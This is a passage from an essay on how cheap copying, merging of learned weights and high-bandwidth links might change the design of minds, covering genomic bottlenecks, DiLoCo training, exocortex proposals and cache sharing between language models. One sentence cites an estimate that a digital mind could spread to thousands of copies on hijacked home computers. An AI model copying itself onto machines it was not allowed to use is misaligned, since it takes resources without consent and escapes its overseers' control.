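A proper test would need capable systems that learn without human text, photographs or demonstrations and face resource limits different from ours. They could learn in a simulated world and be rewarded only for results. Researchers would then relax one resource limit after another and see which features of the human-type mind disappear. Clune and colleagues did this on a small scale when they evolved networks with and without a penalty on connections.

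| Feature | What to make cheaper | Result that would favour the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Broad skills in one package | Exchange between specialists | Groups of specialists outperform generalists |
| Narrow attention | Hidden units and training time | Systems handle many unrelated tasks at once |
| One body | Running copies of a trained controller | One mind controls many bodies |
| Private memories | Reading and copying memories | Agents pool what they have learned |
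| Exchange through language | Bandwidth between agents | Agents exchange internal activity and develop no word-like code |

A feature that persisted however tight or loose the limits were would probably be useful to minds in general. Researchers would have to let the search change the architecture as well as the weights, because otherwise they might find only what they had built in, a concern raised in the dispute over grid cells. They would also need many runs, since any one run might miss a useful feature.

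Existing studies each do part of this. The DINOv3 work varied the model's size and training images, but it concerns only vision. The theory of grid cells varies both the number of neurons and the network's task, but only for keeping track of position. Most research on convergence also concerns networks that only take in pictures or text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends it to networks that predict the effects of actions, which is closer to what a mind has to do.

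Capability is likely to be the hardest requirement to meet. Small networks can show whether attention narrows or modules form, but they may be too simple to have any use for language, so its absence would be weak evidence. If capable agents trained without human data and connected by fast links still communicated in something like words, the result would be easier to interpret, because neither imitation nor a shortage of bandwidth could explain it.

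## Copying what has been learned

No experiment has yet removed all of the brain's limits from a capable mind, but artificial networks already lack one of them, because what they learn can be copied. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers in a file, and anyone with the file can run the trained network. We can't copy what a brain has learned this way. A surgeon can teach her skills, but her children don't inherit them.

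Genes cannot carry learned connections either. The body cannot turn a change in the brain into a matching change in its DNA, and the human genome is far too small to store those connections.

### The genomic bottleneck

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares estimates of the information needed to list a brain's connections with the information a genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A list with one bit for every possible connection would take 302², or about 91,000, bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and listing their connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, which is 100,000 to a million times more than the roughly one billion bits the human genome can hold.

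The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain, not a complete wiring diagram. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, called this the genomic bottleneck. He argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning methods, and that animals' innate wiring lets them learn very rapidly. A copyable mind has less need to learn rapidly, because only the original needs training.

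Shuvaev and colleagues built a bottleneck of this kind into artificial networks. A small network plays the part of the genome. It receives the labels of two neurons in a much larger network and gives the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole large network. The researchers wanted a genome G that was small but produced a network that worked well from birth. This amounts to minimising

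E₀(G) + γ · H(G),

where E₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how heavily size counts. They trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to the resulting weights, used it to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times.

The large network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 adjustable numbers. A genome of 1,973 numbers produced a network that was right 94% of the time at birth, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. A genome of 613 numbers produced a network that was right 79% of the time at birth. In a simple video game, performance at birth stayed excellent even when the genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network.

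The compression sometimes improved what the network learned. A simulated cheetah trained without compression often moved forward in odd ways, such as tumbling or sliding on its chin. Cheetahs whose networks were grown from a compressed genome ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that, for networks with internal memory, compressed solutions performed as well as directly trained ones on two tasks and may have been more robust.

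These results show that a narrow channel between generations can be useful, but they are not evidence against copying. Compression was unavoidable in evolution, but a designer who can copy a network in full can still compress it when that helps.

### What inherited learning is worth

Shuvaev and colleagues admit that their method is unrealistic in one respect. The weights that each large network learned shaped the next genome, as if a parent's practice could alter its children's genes. This is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist who thought that animals pass on what they acquire during life. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) makes the same criticism of several simulations. The criticism is fair if the simulations are meant as models of evolution, but engineers can use what one network has learned to shape the next.

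David Ackley and Michael Littman tested the value of inherited learning in 1994. According to a review by Rephael Tzadik, the task was to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible ran between the groups. Each individual was a string of bits, one per point, that encoded a division. During its life, it tried small changes and kept those that helped. It then passed the improved string to its offspring in the Lamarckian version, but passed on the string it was born with in the Darwinian version.

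About a million individuals lived in 16,384 cells of 64. They mated only within their cell, and one from each cell moved to a nearby cell every generation. This slowed the spread of good solutions, which mattered because inherited learning can make a population settle too early on a mediocre one. With 320 points, the Lamarckian population found the perfect division after about 18,000 generations. The Darwinian population had not found it after 20,000 generations, and Tzadik judged from its progress that even 200,000 might not be enough. With 768 points, the experiment failed to converge.

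Sources disagree about the size of the gain. Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* describes the Lamarckian solutions as almost twice as good, while Tzadik puts the difference at about 1.5%, based on the published graph. Kelly does not explain his measure, and the scale Tzadik gives for the graph does not match his percentage (one number seems to have an extra zero). The experiment is evidence that inherited learning helped on this problem, but weaker evidence of how much.

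Ackley and Littman explain why nature lacks this kind of inheritance. For a blacksmith to pass on his strong arms, his body would have to work out which changes to his genes would produce such arms, and tracing development backwards is extremely hard. In their experiment, the same string served as both gene and body, so no tracing was needed. A network's weights also serve as both, so the explanation applies to networks even though the experiment used only strings of bits.

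Learning can also speed up evolution without being inherited. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan considered adaptations that work only when many parts are right at once. An animal born with most of the parts can learn the rest, so selection can favor it for having most of them. They found that each learning trial could help evolution almost as much as producing and testing a new organism. Animals get some of the benefit of inherited learning this way, but each generation has to learn the missing parts again.

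### Mortal and immortal machines

Hinton points out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing. In return, every machine runs the same program in the same way, so learned weights can be copied between machines and a trained network can outlive any one of them.

An analog machine, which computes with continuous quantities such as voltages, could use much less power by learning to exploit the quirks of its own parts. But the weights it learned would not work on another machine, because no other machine has exactly the same quirks. The knowledge is therefore lost when the hardware fails, which is why Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal. A new machine can learn to imitate the old one's outputs, but he compares this to education and calls it slow and painful.

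Brains are mortal in this sense, and Hinton thinks this puts them at a great disadvantage. Thousands of identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and share what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Analog machines might be less mortal than he suggests. In a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a user called the gears to ascension accepted that an exact copy would not behave just like the original, because the original has learned to make use of its own errors. But engineers could scan the chip, use another trained system to convert the scan for new hardware, and let the copy finish by imitating the original, which should give a better replica than imitation alone. Another commenter doubted that many people would want mortal machines unless they cost far less than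 digital ones, because being able to duplicate a model is so valuable.

Nobody in this exchange reports having tried the method, and a living brain would be much harder to scan than a chip. The reply is still plausible for machines, because engineers could design them to be copied and accept somewhat higher energy use. Mortal and immortal hardware would then differ partly in how hard they are to copy.

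### How copying changes the best design

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists copying among the ways in which a mind on a computer might outdo a person. His list has four parts:

- Hardware: such a mind could run faster and do more in parallel.
- Self-improvement: it could improve its algorithms, design new modules and change its own motives.
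- Co-operation: it could copy itself, co-operate perfectly with its copies, communicate better and transfer skills.
- Human handicaps: it could avoid people's limited computing power, faulty rules of thumb and self-serving reasoning.

A mind that can be copied could try a change on thousands of copies and delete the ones the change harmed. An upload could save a copy of itself while rested and motivated, and start again from that copy whenever it got tired.

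Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to figures Sotala cites, and the child takes two or three decades to begin productive work. Copying a digital mind requires only the hardware to run the copy. The number of possible copies depends on how much computing power each one needs. Sotala calculates that a mind needing 10¹³ operations a second could spread to 12,000 copies on hijacked home computers, if these were a hundred times faster than those of 2012. The estimates he cites for an upload start at 10¹⁸ operations a second. If an upload needs that much, the same computers together could not run even one.

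When copies are cheap, it makes sense to spend more on training the original. Suppose a generalist costs 100 to train and 1 per task, while a specialist costs 1,000 to train and 0.5 per task. Suppose also that each worker does 500 tasks in its career.

| Workers | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 600 | 1,250 |
| 100 workers, each with its own training | 60,000 | 125,000 |
| 100 copies, one training | 50,100 | 26,000 |

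Without copying, the generalist is cheaper for any number of workers, because every specialist has to pay the 1,000 again. With copying, the specialist costs about half as much. Its extra training costs 900 and saves 0.5 per task, so it pays off after

900 / 0.5 = 1,800 tasks,

and four copies are enough to reach that number. A single worker could also reach it in a career almost four times as long. In this respect, copying and a longer life have the same effect, and human minds have neither.

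This works even if copying takes some effort. Suppose each extra specialist adds r to the total, perhaps because the hardware is analog and the copy needs some retraining. The total for a hundred specialists is then 26,000 + 99r, which is less than the 60,000 for separately trained generalists if r is below about 343. A copying method that saved only two thirds of the training would therefore be enough to change the best design. Human teaching also copies skills, but it rarely saves that much of the learner's time.

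Copying favors specialists in the example only because all the tasks are alike. With k kinds of task, a workforce of specialists needs k trainings. A designer who can copy minds might instead train a generalist that needs a lot of training but does every kind of task efficiently. Suppose the generalist takes 10,000 units of resources to train and 0.5 per task, and the same 50,000 tasks are divided evenly among the kinds.

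| Kinds of task | Cheap generalist | Specialists | Expensive generalist | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,100 | 26,000 | 35,000 | Specialist |
| 5 | 50,100 | 30,000 | 35,000 | Specialists |
| 20 | 50,100 | 45,000 | 35,000 | Expensive generalist |
| 40 | 50,100 | 65,000 | 35,000 | Expensive generalist |

The expensive generalist is the best design once there are more than ten kinds of task. For a single worker with 500 tasks it would cost 10,250, so nobody would train one that couldn't be copied. Large language models look like this third design, since a developer trains one costly model and runs it for many users with different needs. Copying clearly favours minds that take a lot of training, but single minds with broad skills could still persist or even become more common. How likely this is depends on how varied the work is and how much extra training breadth requires.

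Copies also help less when work has to proceed in order. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from n processors when a fraction f of the work can proceed in parallel:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

The law also applies to copies of a mind. If 90% of a project can proceed in parallel, 100 copies finish it about nine times as fast as one, and no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast. More copies can, however, complete a larger project in the same time, as Sotala notes often happens with parallel computers.

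### Merging what the copies learn

The copies discussed so far stop learning once they start work. If they keep learning from their separate experience, each acquires knowledge the others lack, and the owner would like to combine it. The simplest way is to average the copies' weights, but this can fail badly.

Two networks can learn the same thing in incompatible ways, so that averaging their weights destroys what both have learned. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is six times the input. A network with a = 2 and b = 3 is always right, and so is one with a = −2 and b = −3. Averaging their weights gives a = 0 and b = 0, so the resulting network always outputs zero.

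Researchers measure this problem by the "loss barrier" between two networks. If θ and θ′ are their weights and L is the error, the barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′).

The barrier is the extra error that a blend of the two networks makes compared with the networks themselves, so averaging them is safe when the barrier is close to zero. In the toy example, with an input of 1 and error measured as the squared difference from the right answer, the barrier is 36.

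Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied how a barrier forms between networks that begin as exact copies. They copied image-recognition networks, made a tiny change to one copy, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier by the end. The same kind of change made much less difference after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only very large changes had any effect.

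Kwok and colleagues tried to repair the mismatch by relabelling the neurons of one copy to match the other's, just as flipping both signs would repair the toy example. This did not lower the barriers. They conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions rather than the same function in a different arrangement.

Networks that share most of their training are therefore much easier to merge. *Model soups* (2022) averaged several versions of a model that differed only in their final training. The average was often better than the best single version, and it took no more computation to run than one model.

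A shared start does not guarantee success, though, and language models seem to be a difficult case. Kwok and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, further from three points in its original training. On two of the five tasks, the copies with the most shared training had the largest barriers. When they trained a newer model, OLMo, on mathematics problems, it was also less stable after longer original training. The researchers suspect that the models had fitted their original data too closely and become brittle.

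The obvious precaution is to merge the copies often, before they drift far apart. In ordinary large-scale training, copies of a model each process a different batch of data and average their changes after every step, so they never differ. Hinton's remark about chatbots refers to this method, which is more like one learner reading many texts at once than a community of minds. The method needs very fast links between the processors.

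A method called DiLoCo lets the copies work alone for longer. M copies start from the same weights θ, and each trains for H steps on its own share of the data. If copy m ends with weights θₘ, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θₘ − θ).

The method then moves the shared weights in the direction of Δ, accounting for the direction of earlier rounds, and sends the result back to every copy. Its developers found that this works much better than replacing the shared weights with the average of the copies' weights.

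*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares different intervals between merges for a language model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Steps between merges | Perplexity, 2 copies | Data sent, 2 copies | Perplexity, 4 copies | Data sent, 4 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.13 | 200,000 GB | 34.12 | 300,000 GB |
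| 128 | 35.35 | 94 GB | 33.33 | 141 GB |
| 512 | 36.37 | 23.6 GB | 35.99 | 35.5 GB |

Merging every 128 steps made two copies slightly worse than merging at every step, but it made four copies slightly better, so the difference at that interval may be mostly noise. Merging every 512 steps made both worse. Merging 128 times less often should cut the data transferred by a factor of 128, but the table shows a factor of about 2,000, so the figure for merging at every step probably includes other traffic. The paper also proposes a variant that cut the data further, to 6.7 GB for two copies, with a perplexity of 35.48.

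In the largest recent test, a Google project described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained eight copies of a model with five billion weights. They divided the weights into 24 pieces and merged one piece at each step, so each piece was merged once every 24 steps. The copies did not have to wait for one another. The merged model scored an average of 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. Models with two and nine billion weights gave similar results.

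This arrangement also copes well with broken hardware. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, where each chip failed about once a year, some chip failed about every half minute. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips, while training with eight separate copies did useful work 88% of the time. When one copy stops, the others continue, and the stopped one can later get the current weights from them, whereas a person who misses a year of school can't copy what their classmates' brains have learned.

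### When merged skills interfere

The copies in these experiments each learned from a different part of the same mixture of text and images. Combining what copies have learned in different trades, such as law and surgery, is harder and closer to what Bostrom's uploads would want.

Suppose two copies start with the same two weights. One learns law, which raises the first weight by 4, and the other learns surgery, which raises the second weight by 4. Averaging the copies raises each weight by only 2, so half of each change is lost. Adding the changes instead would keep both in full. But if learning law raises a weight by 4 and learning surgery lowers the same weight by 4, the changes cancel out whether they are averaged or added. This is likely to happen more often when the two skills rely on more of the same weights, and Musslick's work suggests that compact networks share many weights between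 skills.

Shuvaev and colleagues found a related kind of interference when they transferred learned weights between tasks. A network that started with weights for recognising digits learned to recognise clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started from random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. But when they moved from photographs of objects to photographs of house numbers, starting with all the old layers cut the training from about 20 passes through the data to one. The benefit came from the early layers, which detect general features of images. When the researchers transferred only the last two layers, the network again learned more slowly than it would have from scratch.

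These experiments replaced one skill with another instead of merging two, so they are only indirect evidence of how much merging would lose. They do suggest that general knowledge will move between minds more easily than expertise.

The way copies merge also affects performance. Douillard and colleagues trained copies on two types of chip that ran at different speeds. When the system merged updates as soon as one copy was ready, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly until more copies were ready brought the score back to 37.0, with no loss of working time.

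Skills can also be combined without merging weights. The owner could keep the lawyer and the surgeon as separate copies and send each task to the right one, which avoids interference but leaves neither copy with both skills. Or the owner could train a new model on the combined data from both. This requires another round of training, but it might be worthwhile if enough copies benefit. Running copies could also exchange their internal activity directly, without changing their weights.

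### Mistakes that every copy makes

A population of copies shares its faults as well as its skills. Suppose each training run has a 1% chance of producing a serious hidden flaw. Among 100 separately trained workers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, but it is practically impossible that all of them do. If the workers are copies of one original, there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that all of them do, though the average number of flawed workers is still one. But the owner of the copies has to test only one mind, and can repair a flaw in all of them at once.

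Shared errors also reduce the value of asking for a second opinion. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If they are exact copies with the same information and no randomness in how they decide, they always agree, and their majority is right 70% of the time. For numerical estimates, averaging n opinions whose errors have a correlation of ρ is as good as averaging

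n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A hundred advisers with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about nine independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth only two.

Kwok and colleagues measured the benefit of variety by combining the answers of an original network and its altered copy. In their image-recognition networks, the combined answers were more accurate when the two differed more in their internal representations. A different type of image model did not show this trend.

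Copies therefore tend to be better at checking one another when they differ, but easier to merge when they are similar. One compromise is to train a few separate originals and copy each of them many times. In the example with 100 specialists, using three originals instead of one would raise the total cost from 26,000 to 28,000, still far below the 50,100 for copied generalists. Having all three do every task and vote on the answer would triple the running cost to 75,000, so voting would make sense only for tasks where a mistake is serious.

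## High-bandwidth links between minds

Merging weights lets copies of a mind pool what they have learned. Minds that work together also need to share their current thoughts, which people do mainly through speech. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) estimated that speech carries about 39 bits a second. Bostrom imagined links between parts of different brains that would carry far more. Whether such links would change the best design for a mind depends on how much slow speech limits people and on what another mind could do with a faster signal.

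### The speed of speech and of deliberate action

Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages. Ten native speakers of each read 15 short texts aloud, and the researchers multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable to get bits per second. A syllable counts for less if the one before it makes it easy to predict, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), a summary from the French research organisation CNRS. The languages ranged from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, and those with less information per syllable were spoken faster. At 39 bits a second, a language with 5 bits per syllable needs nearly 8 syllables a second, while one with 8 bits needs fewer than 5.

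Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, arrive at an even lower figure of about 10 bits a second for deliberate behaviour of many kinds. A skilled typist, for example, produces

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Each character counts for only one bit because English is so predictable. The same method gives 13 bits a second for English narration at a comfortable speed, so much of the gap between 10 and 39 bits a second probably comes from how the bits are counted. A listener who follows the meaning can predict far more of what comes next than they could from the previous syllable alone.

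Slow hands do not seem to cause the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without seeing it. One record holder memorised one of about 2⁶⁵ possible positions in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. Competitors also tend to spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it, whereas we would expect turning to take most of the time if the hands were the bottleneck. The senses, by contrast, deliver about a billion bits a second.

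Sauerbrei and Pruszynski contest the figure of 10 bits, objecting that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the nervous system. Xie and Alanwar report this objection in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) and use the figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice, which seems right. The measurements also come from people using ordinary bodies, so Jiang leaves open in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) whether people have a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches their behaviour.

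The corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, is a much faster link than speech. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, count 200 to 250 million fibres in it. If each fibre carried 10 bits a second, Zheng and Meister's estimate for a typical neuron in the cortex, the bundle would carry at least 2 billion bits a second. This is probably too high, because many fibres must carry similar signals, but even a hundredth of it would be about half a million times the rate of speech.

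To compare these rates with a computer's, suppose someone wants to send an artificial network with a trillion 16-bit weights, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

| Link | Bits per second | Time to send the network |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate behaviour | 10 | 51,000 years |
| Speech | 39 | 13,000 years |
| Corpus callosum (rough estimate) | 2 billion | 2.2 hours |
| Fast link in a data centre | 400 billion | 40 seconds |

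The comparison somewhat understates what speech can do, since people can teach without describing the state of their brains. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a codebook that both speakers already have. The word "car" takes a few bytes and a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand, but the word is often enough because the listener already knows what cars are like. The shorter message is less precise, however. One experiment they cite found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of a common noun such as "penguin" among 100 people, who mostly assumed that everyone else shared theirs.

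Xie and Alanwar give two reasons why people need language. The first is that minds are separate and the channel between them is noisy, so a shared set of clearly distinct signals helps. This applies to fast minds as much as slow ones. The second is that deliberate thought is slow, which explains why language carries so little information per second and compresses so much. A machine without this speed limit can still need a shared code. Exchange through language, one of the five features of a human-type mind, could therefore partly persist on better hardware.

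Speeding up a mind also speeds up its speech. Two uploads running a thousand times faster than people could talk to each other at 39,000 bits a second in ordinary sentences, which would cut the 13,000 years in the table to 13. But their conversation would still be as slow relative to their thoughts as ours is, unless they used a different kind of link.

### Connecting brains through an artificial cortex

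Sotala and Valpola suggest that the simplest way to link the minds of living people would be to wire two brains together directly. The link would be modelled on the corpus callosum, and they think it would need at least millions of connections. They expect the two minds to fuse into one with a single focus of attention. Knowledge would pass between the brains only while they stayed fused, and after separating, each person might lose access to what the other knew.

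They therefore prefer to go through an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the cortex. Their proposal has four steps:

1. Surgeons connect the exocortex to one person's brain.
2. The brain and the exocortex learn what each other's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years, like learning a skill or recovering from a brain injury.
3. The exocortex gradually takes over some of the person's memories and thinking, or at least becomes an interface to them.
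4. Engineers link it to another person's exocortex through a standard interface, which each user has to learn only once and can then use with strangers, as with a language.

The learning in the second step depends on a theory of attention called biased competition. Several interpretations compete within each area of the cortex, and signals from other areas help determine which one wins. If a dim shape could be a dog or a cat, for example, a bark favours the dog, and soon most areas represent the same dog. Sotala and Valpola argue that an exocortex would become part of the mind if it followed the same rule and had enough connections to influence which interpretations win in the brain, or for the brain to influence which ones win in the exocortex.

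Such a link could help most when people do not know what to ask. Suppose a problem in economics resembles one in physics, but only someone who knows both subjects deeply would notice. An economist and a physicist could find the resemblance by talking, but only after long explanations that neither had any reason to begin. If each could draw on the other's knowledge as if it were their own, one of them might notice the resemblance without those explanations.

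The proposal needs three assumptions about the brain. One is that most of the cortex runs variations of a single basic algorithm, so engineers don't have to reproduce hundreds of different ones. Sotala and Valpola cite experiments in which surgeons routed signals from the eyes of young animals to the hearing area, which then developed visual representations. Adults can also learn to see, in a sense, through a device that presses patterns onto the tongue. This is good evidence that the cortex can handle unfamiliar input, but it doesn't establish that there is a single algorithm. Adult brains are also much less flexible than young ones. An adult who loses the area for colour vision does not regain colour vision, whereas a young child probably would.

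They also assume that neuroscientists already understand the cortex well enough to build something compatible with it, which was optimistic in 2012. Models of biased competition reproduce many features of attention, but simulating attention is far from building a device that shares a person's memories.

The remaining assumption is that the cortex can move information between its parts without outside help. This seems to happen with memories, which form in the hippocampus and are later stored in the cortex. But the hippocampus and the cortex evolved together and grow together, so their sharing of memories is weak evidence that the cortex could do the same with a device connected in middle age. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they pass over many details, which experiments would have to settle.

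Uploading would make the connections much easier to create. If one computer emulates two brains, linking a neuron in one to a neuron in the other is no harder than linking two neurons within the same brain. But it would still be unclear which neurons to link, since no neuron in one adult brain has an exact counterpart in another. The two brains would need time to learn each other's signals, although the emulations could run fast so that this took less real time.

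### Evidence from split brains, joined twins and implants

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain. Sotala and Valpola, following the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, say that each half then has its own knowledge, preferences, attention and control of movement, and they infer that two conscious minds result. They expect that joining two brains would instead merge two minds into one.

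Researchers dispute how completely the mind divides. In 2017 Yaïr Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate, in speech or with either hand, where an object had appeared anywhere in their field of view, but could not compare objects shown to different halves of the brain. So perception may divide more than control does. The operation shows what happens when a brain loses a link it has had since early childhood, so it is weaker evidence about adding a link between adults, whose brains have never learned to use one.

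Some mammals provide evidence that memories can cross such a link. They can sleep with one half of the brain at a time, and the half that slept reportedly has no memory of what happened while it slept until both halves have been awake together. Here, too, the halves have had a lifetime to learn each other's signals.

Twins with joined brains are the closest natural example of a link between two people. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, have a bridge of tissue between their thalami, structures deep in the brain that relay signals from the senses. Relatives and doctors have described one girl reacting to something the other touched or tasted, and one reporting what the other could see. Yet the twins have different personalities and tastes. Their case suggests that two people can share sensations without fusing into one, at least when the link has existed since before birth and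 does not run directly between their cortices. Most of the evidence comes from family, doctors and journalists rather than published experiments, so it does not establish how much information the bridge carries.

Brain implants are the closest engineers have come to such links, and their results depend surprisingly little on the number of channels. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve with only about 16 to 22 electrodes, although the nerve has about 31,000 fast, insulated fibres, according to Xie and Alanwar. Many recipients can still follow everyday speech without looking at the speaker's face. Eye implants have done much worse. Zheng and Meister reported in 2024 that, after decades of work, the patients with these implants were all still legally blind. Zheng and Meister recommend sending patients only the result of visual processing, for instance by having a computer describe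 the scene aloud.

Implants that read signals from the brain are also slow. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 system that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. A 2023 system they cite decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second. These devices can greatly help people who cannot speak. Zheng and Meister think people who can speak would do as well by giving a few spoken commands to a clever machine, without surgery.

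There is some evidence that brains can learn to use a new channel. Sotala and Valpola describe rats with electrodes in the motor and visual cortex. The rats learned to adjust their motor cortex output using feedback that researchers sent to the visual cortex. This supports the step in which brain and exocortex learn each other's signals, but only for a very simple signal. No implant has yet given one person direct access to another's knowledge.

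### Does bandwidth limit thought?

Serruya (2026), in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, disputes the expectation of some investors in brain implants that more channels will make people cleverer. Bonobos have eyes, ears and hands much like ours, and so take in and put out about as much information as we do, but the internal architecture of their brains is different, including the prefrontal cortex and the circuits for language. He concludes that a bonobo with a perfect implant "remains a bonobo". He adds that slow neurons limit the whole system to about one or two hundred cycles a second, however fast the interface is.

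This is a good argument against expecting channels alone to produce intelligence. But a brain with the right architecture might still gain from them, because architecture and bandwidth can both limit a mind. A bonobo may be unable to use more bandwidth because it lacks language circuits, while a person who has those circuits may be limited by bandwidth.

The comparison, however, concerns a brain's links to its senses and muscles. A link to another mind would give access to circuits and knowledge that the first mind lacks, and so would change the architecture of the combined system. The two halves of a human brain already work this way. The history of writing also offers some support. Writing is too recent to have shaped the human genome, as Xie and Alanwar point out, but people with writing have built things that people with the same brains could not build before. Writing helped mostly by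 making messages last, though, so it is better evidence for the value of exchange than of speed.

Serruya's remedy is a parallel structure with brain-like circuits that develops alongside the brain over time, which is close to an exocortex. Sotala and Valpola's proposal also relies on slow learning, not just on more connections, so he agrees with them more than his title suggests.

Jiang distinguishes between how many signals an interface can record or stimulate, how many distinct brain states a computer can decode from them, and how much a person can use or express. More electrodes can raise all three at first by bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors. After that, the gains shrink because the user still has to form an intention and confirm it. A system that reads language from the brain might pick up words that a person was reading silently or had decided not to say, and these do not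 count as messages until the person chooses to send them.

Jiang also doubts that an interface could install physical skills in a brain. A pattern of brain activity copied from a pianist would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting errors. Fast stimulation might speed up practice but would not replace it. This objection is weaker for uploads with identical simulated bodies. It is weaker still for knowledge that does not involve a body, which Jiang deliberately sets aside.

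### How one language model can pass its activity to another

Researchers can use language models to test fast links between systems that already do useful intellectual work. When two models exchange text, one has to turn its internal activity into a message, token by token, and the other has to read it and build up its own internal activity.

A more direct method uses the model's cache. For every token it reads, a model computes two lists of numbers in each layer, a key k and a value v, and stores them. When it processes a later token, it computes a query q and gives each stored token i a weight

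wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ),

leaving aside a scaling factor. It then takes in the sum of all the values, Σ wᵢvᵢ. The key thus determines when a token is relevant, and the value determines what it contributes. Passing activity between two models takes four steps:

1. The sending model reads the problem and fills its cache with keys and values.
2. The system copies them, layer by layer, and translates them if the models differ.
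3. The receiving model adds them to its own cache or blends them into it.
4. The receiving model writes its answer, and its queries draw on the new entries much as if it had computed them itself.

The cache for a sentence can hold more information than the sentence itself. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) tested a model on questions with and without solved examples placed before them. It answered 58.4% correctly without the examples and 63.4% with them. They then deleted the examples' cache entries after the model had read both the examples and the question, leaving only the entries for the question, and it still answered 62.3% correctly. The words of the question were the same in every case, but their keys and values now carried most of the benefit of the examples.

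Two copies of a model can exchange caches directly because they represent information in the same way. Different models may not. Suppose the sender stores hot things under the key (1, 0) and cold things under (0, 1), while the receiver does the reverse. The receiver's query for something hot is then (0, 3). The product q · k is 0 for the sender's hot entry and 3 for its cold entry. Since exp(3) is about 20, the receiver gives the cold entry about 95% of the weight and retrieves the wrong information. A translator that swaps the two numbers in each key would fix this. Real models use far more numbers and differ in much less regular ways, so engineers have to train the translator.

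### Different models with a trained translator

Fu and colleagues call the sending model the Sharer and the receiving model the Receiver. Both read the same question. For each layer n of the Receiver, a small network F combines the Receiver's cache C with the Sharer's cache S from a matching layer:

new Cₙ = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, S).

Fu and colleagues matched the two models' layers from the last one backwards, and a learned switch controls whether each layer receives the Sharer's information. They trained only the connecting networks, on 500,000 examples of general instructions, and left both language models unchanged.

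They tested the method on four sets of multiple-choice questions covering science, general knowledge and Chinese-language subjects. The Receiver was always Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In the comparison with text, the Sharer wrote an analysis of each question, which the Receiver read before answering. The table shows average results across the four sets.

| Sharer | Receiver alone | Sharer alone | With text | With cache | Seconds, text | Seconds, cache |
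|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37.0% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 48.0% | 1.21 | 0.35 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 37.0% | 32.4% | 42.4% | 46.6% | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.0% | 2.6% | 45.8% | 48.8% | 5.69 | 0.40 |

The last Sharer did so badly alone because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions and often didn't. It still contained enough knowledge to help the Receiver, and exchanging caches instead of text avoided its long, rambling messages.

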